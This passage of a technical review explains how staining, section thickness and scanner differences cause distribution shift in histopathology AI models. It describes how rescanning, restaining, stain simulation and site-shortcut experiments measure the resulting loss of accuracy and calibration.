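# Staining and scanner differences between laboratories as a test case for distribution shift

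## Why the same tissue looks different in different laboratories

Histopathology is the diagnosis of disease from thin slices of tissue under a microscope, and nearly every cancer diagnosis depends on it. The slices are almost transparent, so a technician dyes them, most often with hematoxylin and eosin (H&E), which colour cell nuclei blue-purple and most other tissue pink. Many laboratories now also scan the glass slide into a digital file called a whole-slide image. Software can then search the image for tumour, grade what it finds or estimate how long the patient will live. It usually uses a neural network trained on slides with known diagnoses.

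No two laboratories make quite the same slide. Pathologists easily compensate for differences in colour, but a network trained on one hospital's slides may lose accuracy on another's while still producing scores. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it now receives. The shift is silent if it makes the model less reliable without producing an error message or other visible sign. Pathology is convenient for studying this problem because a technician can rescan the same glass slide on another machine, and the diagnosis stays the same.

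### From biopsy to image file

*Decoding (digital) histopathology* (2026), a guide for computer scientists by Dammak, Caputo and colleagues, follows a patient's tissue through the laboratory and describes the final image as a product of "standardized but manual laboratory craftsmanship". Surgical instruments may scorch or crush the edges of the sample before it reaches the laboratory. The tissue starts to decay once it loses its blood supply. Fixation halts the decay with a formaldehyde solution, which links proteins to one another. Incomplete fixation distorts the shapes of cells, and no later step can correct the distortion.

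Someone then chooses which parts of the specimen to examine and may ink its margins, and the ink stays visible on the slide. Baths of alcohol and xylene remove the water, paraffin wax replaces it, and the technician embeds the sample in a wax block. The tissue's position in the block determines the plane of the image, so a badly oriented gland may appear at an unhelpful angle or not at all.

A microtome cuts thin sections from the block, typically 2 to 5 µm thick (1 µm is a thousandth of a millimetre). Sections can fold or tear during cutting, and folds make the scanned image blurry. Thickness also affects how a section looks, even when the cut is clean. In *Impact of Tissue Thickness on Computational Quantification of Features*, Shah, Polónia and colleagues (2025) took normal thyroid tissue from 16 surgical specimens and had one technician cut each block at eight thicknesses between 0.5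 and 10 µm. They stained all the slides in one batch and scanned them on one machine. Thicker sections were darker and blurrier, with higher measured contrast and more uniform texture inside the nuclei. The green and blue channels lost proportionally more light than the red, so colour changed along with brightness. Much of the tested range lies outside routine practice. Between 2 and 5 µm, contrast and nuclear texture differed significantly from the common 3 µm setting only at 5 µm, though the average intensity of the nuclei already differed at 2 µm.

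Staining is the best-known source of variation. A stain's appearance depends on the dye recipe, the time the slide spends in the dye, the age and temperature of the solution, and pathologists' preferences. According to *Virtual Evaluation of Hematoxylin & Eosin via Digital Pathology Survey (VEED) Project* (2026), pathologists differ in the balance they like between the two dyes, and the profession has no universally accepted objective standard for an adequate H&E stain.

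Automatic staining machines reduce the variation but don't remove it. In *Quantitative assessment of H&E staining for pathology*, Dunn, Brettle and colleagues (2024) fixed discs of dye-absorbing film to glass slides and ran them through three machines of the same model, on the same protocol, in one working clinical laboratory. The standard deviation of dye uptake was 6% to 9% of the mean among 30 slides stained together in one machine, and 23% to 30% over five working days. These percentages probably overstate the variation in tissue, because the colour of the film varied about three times as much as the colour of liver sections in a side-by-side test. But tissue shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. Gray and colleagues, whose measurements appear in *Color standardization and optimization in whole slide imaging*, found that the ratio of the two dyes differed by an average of 0.47% between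 slides stained on the same day and 8.32% between slides stained on different days. A model validated on one week's slides has therefore been tested on only part of the variation within a hospital.

After staining, the technician seals the section under a second, thinner piece of glass. Bubbles may form in the mounting medium, and tissue that sticks out beyond the cover looks dark and blurred.

The scanner also affects how the tissue looks. Colour depends partly on the scanner's calibration, and sharpness depends on its lens. If two scanners both record 0.25 µm per pixel, the one whose lens gathers light over a narrower angle will produce a blurrier image. Some scanners photograph the slide in squares and stitch them together, which can leave seams or cut a cell in two. Others scan it in lines, which may leave faint bands. The image of a large slide can exceed 100,000 pixels on each side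 and 10 gigabytes, so the software normally compresses the file, and strong compression alters fine texture.

A pathologist who dislikes a slide can usually ask for another section, but an algorithm normally has to work with the file it gets. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) explain in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* that traces of preparation, staining and digitization combine with real differences between hospitals' patients to form a site signature. This signature consists of the image traits, whatever their origin, that a model can use to identify a slide's site, meaning the hospital or laboratory that prepared it.

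### How a model turns a slide into a score

A whole-slide image is too large for most networks to process at once, so software cuts it into small square tiles. A network converts each tile into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the image. *Biased data, biased AI* (Dehkharghanian, Asilian Bidgoli and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical set-up, in which a tile of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels becomes a list of 1,024 numbers. Tiles that the network treats as similar receive similar lists, but the similarity is not necessarily medical. Two tiles may have similar lists because both contain the same kind of tumour, or because both are unusually pink.

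Developers increasingly take their embeddings from a foundation model, a large network pretrained on many unlabelled images. Dammak and colleagues name UNI and Virchow2 among those in use for pathology. The developer then trains a much smaller classifier that combines the embeddings of all the tiles on a slide into a score for the slide. This approach needs much less labelled data, but it also allows many diagnostic tools to depend on the same foundation model. If that model's embeddings contain information about the colour of the stain or the blur of the scanner, every one of those tools receives it.

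Two measures of performance recur in this field, AUC and calibration, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 100 slides a tumour probability of 0.8, about 80 of them contain tumour. If a new scanner lowers every score by 0.2, the order of the cases stays the same, and so does the AUC. But a clinic that reviews every slide scoring above 0.5 will now miss a tumour whose score has fallen from 0.6 to 0.4. A shift is therefore harmful if it lowers a model's accuracy or makes its probabilities misleading, and a high AUC alone does not rule this out.

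### Three kinds of shift

Write X for the image and Y for the diagnosis. Their joint distribution, which says how often each image occurs together with each diagnosis, factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X) = P(Y) · P(X | Y)

Jahanifar, Raza and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Generalization in Computational Pathology*, sort shifts by the factor that changes.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), differs between the training data and the new site. For example, a set of slides scanned on two machines can have visibly different colours but the same diagnoses. Textbook definitions often also require P(Y | X), the probability of a diagnosis given the image, to stay fixed, but a bad scan can change it. If blur removes the detail that separates a benign nucleus from a malignant one, the image contains less evidence of the disease even though the disease itself is unchanged.

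Label shift, which Jahanifar and colleagues call prior shift, is a change in P(Y), the frequency of the disease. A detector of dividing cells may be trained on tiles chosen because they contain many such cells, then used on whole slides where they are rare. If a detector catches 90% of tumour tiles and wrongly flags 10% of normal ones, then 90% of the tiles it flags contain tumour when half of all tiles do. When only one tile in twenty contains tumour, that falls to 32%, even though the stain, scanner and network have not changed.

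Concept shift is a change in P(Y | X), the link between image and diagnosis, so that the same image goes with a different diagnosis. Pathologists' habits are one cause. *A bottom-up initiated digital external quality assessment scheme* describes a Swedish exercise in which 27 pathology departments graded the same digital slides of breast cancer. Their agreement, on the kappa scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.50 in 2021 and 0.64 in a second round in 2023. A model that has learned one department's grading will be counted as wrong at another department that grades the same images differently. The diagnosis can also depend on information that isn't on the slide. Dammak and colleagues point out that identical tissue may mean ulcerative colitis in one patient and a colitis associated with diverticula in another, and only the clinical history distinguishes them.

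Real shifts seldom fit a single category. A new hospital with more disease also produces more diseased-looking images, so P(X) changes whenever P(Y) does. Jahanifar and colleagues add a fourth type, in which only one class changes in appearance, as when tumour cells come from patients at a later stage. The categories are still useful because they call for different remedies. Correcting an image's colours may help with a new stain, but it won't help when pathologists grade differently.

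### A natural experiment, within limits

In a natural experiment, circumstances change one thing and leave the rest alone, so an observer can attribute the outcome to that change. Most deployed models don't encounter changes this isolated. For example, *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021), a collection of ten datasets with realistic shifts, includes photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. Any two of these cameras differ in lighting and angle, but also in the vegetation in the background and the animals that walk past, and nobody can send the same animals past both to isolate the effect of the camera.

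If the same slide is scanned on two scanners, the patient, tissue and diagnosis are the same in both files, so if a classifier's score falls from 0.9 to 0.4, the scanner is the likely cause. But two scans from a single machine can also differ, so a careful comparison includes a repeat scan on the original scanner. Shaker, Sardana and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy of whole slide image based image analysis is adversely affected*, found that the age of the stained slide and of the paraffin block also reduces the accuracy of image analysis. If the second scan is made years after the first, the comparison therefore mixes the effect of the scanner with the effect of the slide's age.

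Comparisons between stains are less exact because researchers usually cut neighbouring sections from one block and stain each differently, and neighbouring sections do not contain exactly the same cells. Ochi, Komura and colleagues (2024), in *Registered multi-device/staining histology image dataset for domain-agnostic machine learning models*, aligned such sections by computer and found a median remaining mismatch of 43 µm, compared with a tile width of only about 110 µm. This may not matter much for telling tumour from muscle, but it does for counting dividing cells, since a cell present in one section can be missing from the next.

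The third comparison, between sites, is the closest to a natural experiment in the usual sense. Hospitals choose their dyes and scanners for their own reasons, and archives usually record where a slide came from. But Koh and colleagues mention that some hospitals see older or sicker patients than others and that the mix of cancer types varies. Labelling habits vary too. For *Multinational, Multicenter Evaluation of Prostate Cancer Tissue in Sub-Saharan Africa*, eight pathologists from five African countries and a specialist from the United States graded the same prostate samples. At first the African pathologists matched the specialist's grade in about 46% of cases, gave a higher grade in 36% and gave a lower one in 18%. So when a model loses accuracy at a new hospital, the cause may be differences in the stain, the patients or the labelling.

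Rescanning the same slides on different scanners isolates the scanner's effect but doesn't measure the effects of fixation, cutting or dye. Comparing slides from different hospitals includes all of these differences, as well as differences between patients, but doesn't show which of them caused a model to fail. Anyone validating a model therefore needs rescans to explain a failure and slides from new hospitals to estimate how often failures will occur.

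### Three datasets

Much of the evidence comes from three public collections, and each suits a different comparison.

Koh and colleagues built CAMELYON17-WILDS from 50 slides of lymph nodes from patients with breast cancer, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. Each tile is 96 pixels square, roughly a tenth of a millimetre across, and the model must decide whether the central 32-pixel square contains any tumour. Three hospitals supply the 302,436 training tiles. Another 33,560 tiles from the same 30 slides are used to check the model in-distribution, meaning on data from the same sources as the training data. The fourth hospital supplies 34,904 tiles for choosing between models, and the fifth supplies 85,054 for the final test. Both of these sets are out-of-distribution, meaning they come from hospitals not represented in training.

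Koh and colleagues picked the fifth hospital because its tiles were the most visually distinctive, so it is a hard test, and accuracy there is a poor estimate of accuracy at an average hospital. They also balanced every set to contain equal numbers of tumour and normal tiles. This removes most label shift and leaves appearance as the main difference, but it also creates a tumour frequency that no clinic would see. The 85,054 tiles all come from ten slides, so they provide less evidence than their number suggests.

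PLISM, the dataset of Ochi and colleagues, instead varies the laboratory work on purpose. Its slides are tissue microarrays, which hold many small samples side by side, in this case from 46 tissue types. The team stained 13 slides, each under a different H&E condition, and scanned every one on seven slide scanners, giving 91 whole-slide images. The aligned tiles from these images form 3,417 groups, each showing one spot of tissue in all 91 versions. A second part of the dataset adds pictures from six phone cameras attached to a microscope. Because every scanner imaged the same slides, researchers can use PLISM to separate the effect of the scanner from that of the stain. However, the range of variation is partly artificial, because two of the staining conditions left slides in hematoxylin for about 24 hours, which no clinic would do. All the tissue came from one hospital, the University of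 Tokyo's, so PLISM is of little use for studying differences between patients or between fixation methods at different sites.

The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA) is the largest of the three and the least controlled. It is a public archive of tumour samples with slides, clinical records and genetic data. *Pan-Cancer Diagnostic Consensus Through Searching Archival Histopathology Images Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports 30,072 slides covering 32 cancer subtypes. Many are frozen sections, made by freezing the tissue instead of fixing it and embedding it in wax, and freezing distorts the tissue in its own way. Dehkharghanian and colleagues kept only the wax-embedded H&E slides and counted 8,579 from 141 institutions. Of these institutions, 24 supplied more than 74% of the slides, and 57 each supplied only one cancer type, so site and disease are correlated.

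Every TCGA sample carries a barcode with a two-character code for its source. Code 02, for example, stands for glioblastoma, a brain tumour, from the MD Anderson cancer center in Texas. In *Quality-Control Policies Shape Model Behaviour in Computational Pathology*, Parreño Centeno, Guan and colleagues (2026) traced 510 of these codes to 166 recorded names, some of which may be aliases of one institution. They warn that the names identify neither the scanner nor the place of scanning. A developer who holds out some TCGA "sites" for testing may therefore exclude a hospital from the training data but still train on slides from the same scanner.

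## Measure the damage by rescanning and restaining

To measure how much a change in appearance worsens a model's performance, a team needs images that differ in appearance and as little else as possible. It can scan the same slides on several machines, have several laboratories stain neighbouring sections of the same tissue, or recolour existing scans by computer. In each case it should keep the model and its decision threshold exactly as the clinic uses them, because adjusting either to suit the new images would hide part of the damage.

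### Scan the same slides again

Rescanning the same slides isolates the effects of the scanner, including its lens, sensor, colour processing and compression. The team scans a set of slides on the scanner for which it validated the model and again on the new one, then compares the model's two scores for each slide. As a baseline, it also compares the scores from repeat scans on a single scanner.

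In *Validation of MSIntuit as an AI-based pre-screening tool for MSI detection*, Saillard, Dubois and colleagues (2023) evaluated an approved test for microsatellite instability (MSI), a fault in DNA repair that occurs in about 15% of colorectal cancers and influences treatment. They scanned the same slides on a Philips and a Roche scanner and set a threshold for each. The test's yes-or-no results from the two scanners agreed with a kappa of 0.82. They also scanned 30 slides eight times each on the Philips scanner alone, and the kappa was again 0.82. The sample is small, but it suggests that most of the disagreement between the two scanners was no larger than one scanner produces by itself, which the team could not have known without the repeat scans.

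Slide-level scores can be compared directly, but comparing individual tiles requires software to align the images first, because two scanners never place the tissue at quite the same coordinates. *SCORPION* (2025) provides 480 regions from 48 slides, each region 0.8 mm wide and matched across five scanners. *UWarp* (2025) describes an alignment method and uses it to compare a breast cancer model's scores on 5,000 matched patches. The scores agreed much better between some pairs of scanners than others, so a good result on one new scanner is weak evidence of how a model will perform on another.

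*Impact of rescanning and normalization on convolutional neural network performance* took the opposite approach and rescanned prostate slides from two outside test sets on one Philips scanner. This removes the scanner as a difference, so any remaining drop in performance must come from the preparation, the stain, the patients or the labels.

The main requirements are access to the glass slides, machines and staff time. At the upper end, *Development of a multi-scanner facility for data acquisition* (Humphries, Kaye and colleagues) describes a laboratory in Leeds with 15 scanners from nine manufacturers and eight full-time staff. It can produce about 4,000 scans and 7 terabytes of images a day. A single validation needs far less, since scanning 300 slides on three machines produces 900 scans. Rescanning a slide has no effect on the patient, whereas a second CT scan means a second dose of radiation.

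A team should decide how it will judge the results before it sees them. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, the protocol for a prostate cancer system, requires researchers to compare the system's predictions on existing scans of 287 slides from five scanners. For each pair of scanners, they must report the agreement and the percentage of slides on which the prediction differs. The number of slides limits how precise that percentage can be. If the prediction changes on none of 300 slides, the true rate of change could still be as high as about 1%.

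### How a stable AUC can hide a broken threshold

Suppose a model scores ten slides, five with tumour and five without, and the clinic treats any score above 0.5 as positive. A new scanner makes the tissue look paler, which cuts the odds implied by every score to a quarter. A score of 0.8 (odds of 4 to 1) would become 0.5 (even odds). The numbers below are invented.

| Slide | Diagnosis | Score, original scanner | Score, new scanner |
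|---|---|---|---|
| A | Tumour | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| B | Tumour | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| C | Tumour | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| D | Tumour | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| E | Benign | 0.55 | 0.23 |
| F | Tumour | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| G | Benign | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| H | Benign | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| I | Benign | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| J | Benign | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Every slide has the same rank on both scanners. Of the 25 possible pairs of a tumour slide and a benign slide, the tumour slide scores higher in 24. The exception is tumour slide F, which scores below benign slide E. The AUC is therefore 24/25, or 0.96, on both scanners.

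For the clinic, the model finds four of the five tumours on the original scanner (80% sensitivity) but only two on the new one (40%). The single false alarm, slide E, also disappears, so anyone who counted only false alarms would think the new scanner was an improvement. Calibration is also worse, because the ten original scores add up to 4.7, close to the true number of tumours, while the new scores add up to only 2.5. Using a threshold of 0.2 on the new scanner would restore the original decisions exactly, but someone would first have to notice that the threshold needed changing.

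Kappa detects the problem because it compares decisions instead of ranks:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The model makes the same decision on both scanners' images for seven slides out of ten. It classifies half the slides as positive on the original scanner and a fifth on the new one, so chance would produce agreement on 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5 of them. Cohen's kappa, which compares two sets of decisions, is then (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more sets.

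Correlation is a poor substitute, although many studies report it. Campanella, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model*, tested EAGLE, a model that predicts from an H&E slide whether a lung tumour has a mutation in the EGFR gene. Its AUC was 0.870 on a Philips scanner, 0.877 on an Aperio and 0.884 on a Pramana, though the three sets of slides were not quite identical. On 224 slides scanned by all three machines, the Philips scores correlated at 0.83 with those from each of the other two, which correlated at 0.94 with each other. Campanella and colleagues take this as evidence of robustness, but two scanners whose scores always differed by 0.2 would correlate perfectly, and EAGLE's proposed use depends on fixed thresholds. In the most cautious setting, a patient skips the rapid genetic test if the score is below 0.004 or above 0.999.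 The clinic needs to know how many slides cross those thresholds when the scanner changes, which correlation doesn't measure.

*Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) uses a more suitable measure for the same mutation. Its dataset has seven scans of each of 323 specimens. Alongside the AUC, it reports the coefficient of variation of each specimen's scores, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean. This coefficient does change when one scanner lowers every score. It doesn't show whether any score crosses a threshold, so changed decisions still need to be counted separately.

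### Fourteen networks on five scanners

In *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) found a milder form of the pattern in the invented example. They scanned each of 384 breast cancer slides from a Stockholm hospital, one per patient, on five machines: two different Grundium scanners, one Philips, and two Hamamatsu scanners of the same model. The two Hamamatsu scanners served as a control, because they should give nearly the same results.

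The team compared 14 feature extractors, the networks that turn tiles into embeddings. Thirteen were pathology models and one had been trained only on ordinary photographs. The researchers trained small classifiers on each extractor's embeddings for five tasks. Three tasks involved predicting the status of ER, PR and HER2, biomarkers that guide breast cancer treatment, and two involved predicting tumour grade. All the training slides came from TCGA. The team trained every classifier ten times on different random splits of the data and ran each version on all five sets of scans. It did not filter blurry tiles out of the test images, because the filter rejected different tiles on different scanners and the team would no longer have been comparing identical tissue.

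AUC stayed largely stable across scanners. The clearest exception was grading, where most extractors did worse on the Grundium scanner that magnifies 20 times instead of 40. The predicted probabilities varied more. The researchers plotted the probabilities from each pair of scanners against each other, so every slide would fall on the diagonal if the scanner had no effect. The Hamamatsu pair came close to this, but in most other pairs, images from one scanner tended to get higher probabilities than images of the same tissue from the other.

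Thiringer and colleagues describe this as a failure of calibration. Their plots compare scanners with each other and not with the diagnoses, so they don't show which scanner's probabilities are wrong. But both sets of scans come from the same patients, so the true frequency of disease is the same for both. If one scanner's probabilities are higher on average, at most one scanner's average can match that frequency.

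To measure changed decisions, the team treated the five scanners as five raters of the same slide. Fleiss' kappa ranged from about 0.4, for the extractor Phikon-v2 on HER2, to 0.85, for CONCHv1.5 on ER. Only 8.8% of the patients were HER2-positive. If a model called 9% of slides positive on every scanner, two scanners would agree on about 84% of slides by chance, and a kappa of 0.4 would mean agreement on 90%. Even then, fewer than half of the slides positive on one scanner would be positive on the other.

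Being large or new did not make a model robust to scanner changes. Virchow2 was trained on 3.1 million slides, yet its embeddings were among those that changed most with the scanner. CONCH and CONCHv1.5, which were trained on images paired with text, were the most consistent but not among the most accurate on the five tasks. A model can also be consistent without being useful. The network trained on photographs gave fairly consistent answers on HER2, but its AUC was poor. Its embeddings of the same slide on different scanners were very close together, but so were its embeddings of different patients.

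A retrieval test avoids that problem. It takes a slide's embedding from one scanner, finds the nearest of the 384 embeddings from another, and checks whether both come from the same slide. An extractor that gives every slide nearly the same embedding will do badly on this test, even if its embeddings change little between scanners. Between the Philips and the 20× Grundium, CONCHv1.5 retrieved the same slide 81.8% of the time and Phikon-v2 only 25.8%.

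The study covers one tissue from one hospital, and the team deliberately used no colour correction. It isolates the difference among the five scanners, but it can't measure how much accuracy the classifiers lost outside TCGA, because every scanner was tested on slides from a new hospital.

### From mitosis detection to less fragile tasks

Earlier results looked much worse. In *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection*, Aubreville (2021) trained a standard object detector to find mitotic figures, the dividing cells that pathologists count when they grade breast cancer. The images came from one Dutch hospital, with 50 cases on each of four scanners, and experts had marked the dividing cells for three of the four. Aubreville trained the detector on images from one scanner at a time and tested it on ten held-out images from each.

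The measure was F1, which is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of cells correctly found, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of cells missed. A perfect detector scores 1. The average F1 was 0.683 when training and test images came from the same scanner. When they came from different scanners, it was 0.325 according to the abstract and 0.359 according to the results section, which matches the paper's table. Either way, the score fell by about half. The drop also depended on which scanner supplied the training images. A detector trained on the Hamamatsu XR scored 0.138 on the Aperio CS2, but one trained on the Aperio scored 0.390 on the Hamamatsu.

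Each scanner had its own 50 patients, so this was not a rescanning study. All the cases came from one hospital, which keeps the staining and patient mix similar, but with ten test images per scanner, the results could vary a lot by chance. Even without a change of scanner, F1 ranged from 0.578 to 0.751, perhaps because some sets of cases were harder. F1 also depends on the detector's threshold, so some of the loss may come from shifted scores rather than a failure to recognize the cells.

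Aubreville also trained a second network to identify the scanner from the detector's internal features. It was wrong less than 9% of the time, but how well it could tell two scanners apart was almost unrelated to how badly the detector performed (a correlation of 0.039), so a visible difference between images does not measure the damage.

Later work has tightened the design. *Multi-Scanner Canine Cutaneous Squamous Cell Carcinoma Histopathology Dataset* (2023) contains images of the same 44 slides of skin cancer from dogs, each scanned on five scanners. The researchers trained a network on images from one scanner to mark out types of tissue and tested it on all five, so differences between patients could not explain a drop in performance. When they trained it on images from a 3DHistech scanner, it misclassified much of the empty background in the other scanners' images. *Distilling Pathology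 Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2026) returns to mitoses and the three scanners that Aubreville used, with 150 cases, although each scanner still has different patients. The researchers hold out one scanner at a time and choose the threshold using only images from the other two. The resulting F1 therefore includes any loss from a threshold that suits the new scanner poorly, as it would in a clinic that installed a new scanner and changed nothing else.

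Some models' output barely changes with a new scanner. In *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology*, Muhammad Ali, Vincent and colleagues (2025) scanned 339 prostate biopsy slides from the Kurdistan region of Iraq on three scanners, one of them cheap and compact. They graded the scans with three models trained on 51,247 Scandinavian slides. Average agreement between scanners, in weighted kappa, ranged from 0.905 to 0.956 across the models. Most slides received the same grade on every scanner, and most of the rest differed by a single grade.

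That result is encouraging, but weighted kappa penalises small changes in grade only lightly. On this six-level scale, from benign to grade 5, a one-level disagreement counts a twenty-fifth as much as the largest possible one. A one-level change can still matter if it crosses the line at which a doctor would recommend treatment. The conditions were also favourable. The team cut fresh sections because older stains had faded, and it rescanned slides by hand when the automatic focus failed.

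*Generalisation of automatic tumour segmentation in histopathological whole-slide images* reports similar stability for a model that outlines tumours. Its outlines' overlap with the correct ones stayed between 82.9% and 84.6% on five scanners. Outlining a tumour depends on large structures, while recognizing a dividing cell depends on fine detail that a slightly blurred scan can destroy. This may be why the two tasks differ so much in stability, though differences in training data could also explain the gap.

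### Stain neighbouring sections in different laboratories

Rescanning a slide doesn't change its dye. To vary the dye, Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, chose one typical case of each of 14 soft-tissue tumours and similar-looking conditions. They cut 30 sections from each block and sent one section per case to each of 30 British hospital laboratories, which stained them using their normal H&E protocols. The returned slides were scanned on three machines, producing 1,243 images.

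This design captures the real variety of hospital staining without adding differences in patients or fixation. It requires much more organization than rescanning and uses up tissue. The tissue also varies between sections. At 4 µm per section, the first and last of 30 sections are at least 116 µm apart, the width of several cells. With one case per diagnosis, the study can show how staining changes the image of a particular tumour, but not how often it would change the diagnosis across patients.

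To separate the scanner's effect from the stain's, Chai and colleagues also took eight cases of each diagnosis, all stained at one hospital, and scanned them on the same three machines. They trained one set of classifiers on each scanner's images and tested them all on separate slides scanned on the Aperio machine. Classifiers that used CONCH-v1.5, Virchow or PRISM were noticeably less accurate when trained on images from another scanner, while those that used TITAN or UNI-v2 lost little accuracy. The results for CONCH-v1.5 conflict with the Stockholm study, which used different tumours and measures and found it among the most consistent extractors. A complete diagnostic model therefore needs to be tested on its own task, even if its foundation model has a reputation for robustness.

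When the team extracted the colours of the two dyes from images of the restained sections, the images grouped mainly by scanner rather than by staining laboratory. Restaining slides but scanning them all on one machine may therefore miss much of the colour variation in the images a model will have to process.

### Simulate the stain

Recolouring existing scans requires no laboratory work. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* (Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues, 2026) sets out a three-step procedure and applies it to models that predict MSI in colorectal cancer.

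The researchers first chose reference stains from PLISM, which has 91 combinations of stain and scanner, leaving out those with overnight exposure to hematoxylin. For each remaining combination, software separated the two dyes and recorded the colour and intensity of each. The researchers then picked four extremes: the weakest stain, the strongest, the one whose two dyes have the most similar colours, and the one whose dyes have the most distinct colours. They measured similarity as the angle between the dyes' colours, which was 5.0° for the most similar pair and 15.9° for the most distinct.

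To check whether the reference stains were realistic for the test slides, the team then measured the same properties in those slides. They came from 738 patients in SurGen, a public collection not used to train any of the models. The software sampled ten tiles from each slide and took the median. The intensities in SurGen covered nearly the same range as the references, but the angles extended from 5.1° to 23.6°, so some real slides had more distinct colours than any of the simulated ones would have.

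In the third step, software recolours every tile to match each reference, and the models run on the original slides and all four altered versions. Two versions change only the intensity and two change only the colours. Schoenpflug and colleagues tested 306 models this way. They trained 300 on TCGA slides, 100 using each of three foundation models. They varied the random seed, the training split and the hospitals included to imitate the range of models a clinic might be offered. The other six were public models.

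On the unaltered slides, AUC ranged from 0.769 to 0.911. Robustness was measured as the gap between a model's best and worst AUC over the five versions, which ranged from 0.007 to 0.079. A model with a gap of 0.079 could look good or mediocre depending on the stain. The correlation between a model's AUC and its gap was −0.22 in the abstract and −0.28 in the results section. More accurate models were slightly steadier, but accuracy accounts for only 5% to 8% of the variation in the gap.

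Robustness is most useful for choosing between models that are equally accurate. Ten of the 306 models had an AUC above 0.90 and a gap below 0.03. One was a public model trained on more than 13,000 patients, with an AUC of 0.911 and a gap of 0.021. The best model built on UNI2-h matched that AUC, and every UNI2-h model among the ten had a gap of 0.013 or less. The confidence intervals for AUC overlapped almost completely, so AUC alone could not have separated the models.

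No stain was bad for every model. The median change in AUC was less than 0.01 under each of the four conditions, but when the two dyes had very similar colours, one model's AUC fell by almost 0.08. The strongest stain produced the best result for 127 of the models, compared with 65 for the unaltered slides. A clinic can therefore learn little about the model it intends to use from an average over many models.

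The whole experiment took 444 hours of computing on graphics processors, and a clinic testing one model would need a small fraction of that. The team also published its reference stains and code, so other groups can run the test without making new slides.

### What simulated stains miss

The simulation treats the image as a mixture of two dyes and suppresses nearly all the colour that they don't explain. Schoenpflug and colleagues acknowledge that blood, dead tissue and heavy pigment respond differently to a real change of stain. The simulation also leaves out folds, bubbles, blur and differences in sharpness between scanners. Recolouring can't restore detail that the original stain never revealed, such as the texture of a nucleus left invisible by weak hematoxylin.

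The simulated laboratories are also unrealistically uniform. Each condition brings every slide to the same target intensity or the same pair of colours, while a real laboratory's slides vary from day to day, as the dye-absorbing films described earlier showed. Removing that variation, much as stain normalization does, may be one reason some models did better on altered slides than on the originals. The protocol also changes intensity and colour separately, so it can't detect a model that tolerates either change alone but fails when they occur together.

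Relying on AUC alone is easier to correct. A model like the one in the invented example would have a gap of zero and count as perfectly robust, even though it missed three out of five tumours on the new scanner. Schoenpflug and colleagues list the stability of scores and calibration as future work. A clinic that adopts the protocol can add these measures with very little extra work. The model has already scored every slide under every condition, so the clinic only has to apply its own threshold to those scores and count the decisions that change.

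## Check whether the model recognizes the hospital

Rescanning and recolouring measure how much a model's scores change when a slide's appearance changes. A separate problem is that a model can learn during training to treat the look of a hospital's slides as evidence of disease. Such a model does well on slides from the hospitals it was trained on, because the link between appearance and disease holds there, but it may fail badly elsewhere.

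### How a hospital becomes a shortcut

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no lasting link to the disease. A site signature can become a shortcut when some hospitals in the training data supply a higher proportion of diseased slides than others. If a cancer centre supplies mostly tumour slides and a general hospital mostly benign ones, a network that distinguishes the two hospitals' stains can guess most diagnoses correctly without recognizing cancer cells.

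Howard and colleagues compared the hospitals that contributed to TCGA's breast cancer collection and found that hormone receptor status, TP53 mutations and progression-free survival all varied significantly between them. Only two of those hospitals had a majority of patients whose cancer progressed within three years. A network could therefore appear to predict a poor outcome by recognizing those two hospitals.

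Kömen, Dippel and colleagues created the problem on purpose in *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?* (2024). They built four training sets of 30,000 tiles each from two Dutch hospitals. Every set has equal numbers of tumour and normal tiles and takes half its tiles from each hospital. The sets differ only in how the tumour and normal tiles are divided between the hospitals.

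| Training set | Hospital A, tumour / normal | Hospital B, tumour / normal | Accuracy from guessing by hospital | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,500 / 7,500 | 7,500 / 7,500 | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | 10,000 / 5,000 | 5,000 / 10,000 | 67% | 0.33 |
| 3 | 12,500 / 2,500 | 2,500 / 12,500 | 83% | 0.67 |
| 4 | 15,000 / 0 | 0 / 15,000 | 100% | 1 |

The last column, which is not from their paper, expresses the link between hospital and diagnosis as a single number. Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, use this statistic for the same purpose. For M slides or tiles,

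V = √( χ² / (M · min(classes − 1, hospitals − 1)) ), where χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

The sum runs over every combination of class and hospital. In the third training set, each of the four counts differs by 5,000 from the 7,500 expected if class and hospital were unrelated, so χ² = 4 × 5,000² / 7,500 ≈ 13,333 and V = √(13,333 / 30,000) ≈ 0.67. In a table as balanced as this one, V equals the difference between the two hospitals' tumour shares, here 83% minus 17%.

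Kömen and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on the embeddings of each of nine foundation models. The test set completely reversed the link between hospital and tissue type, with all normal tiles from hospital A and all tumour tiles from hospital B. A classifier that relied only on the hospital would therefore get every tile wrong. Accuracy was above 90% after training on the first set and significantly lower after training on the third. With the fourth, it fell below the 50% expected from guessing, and below 20% for some models.

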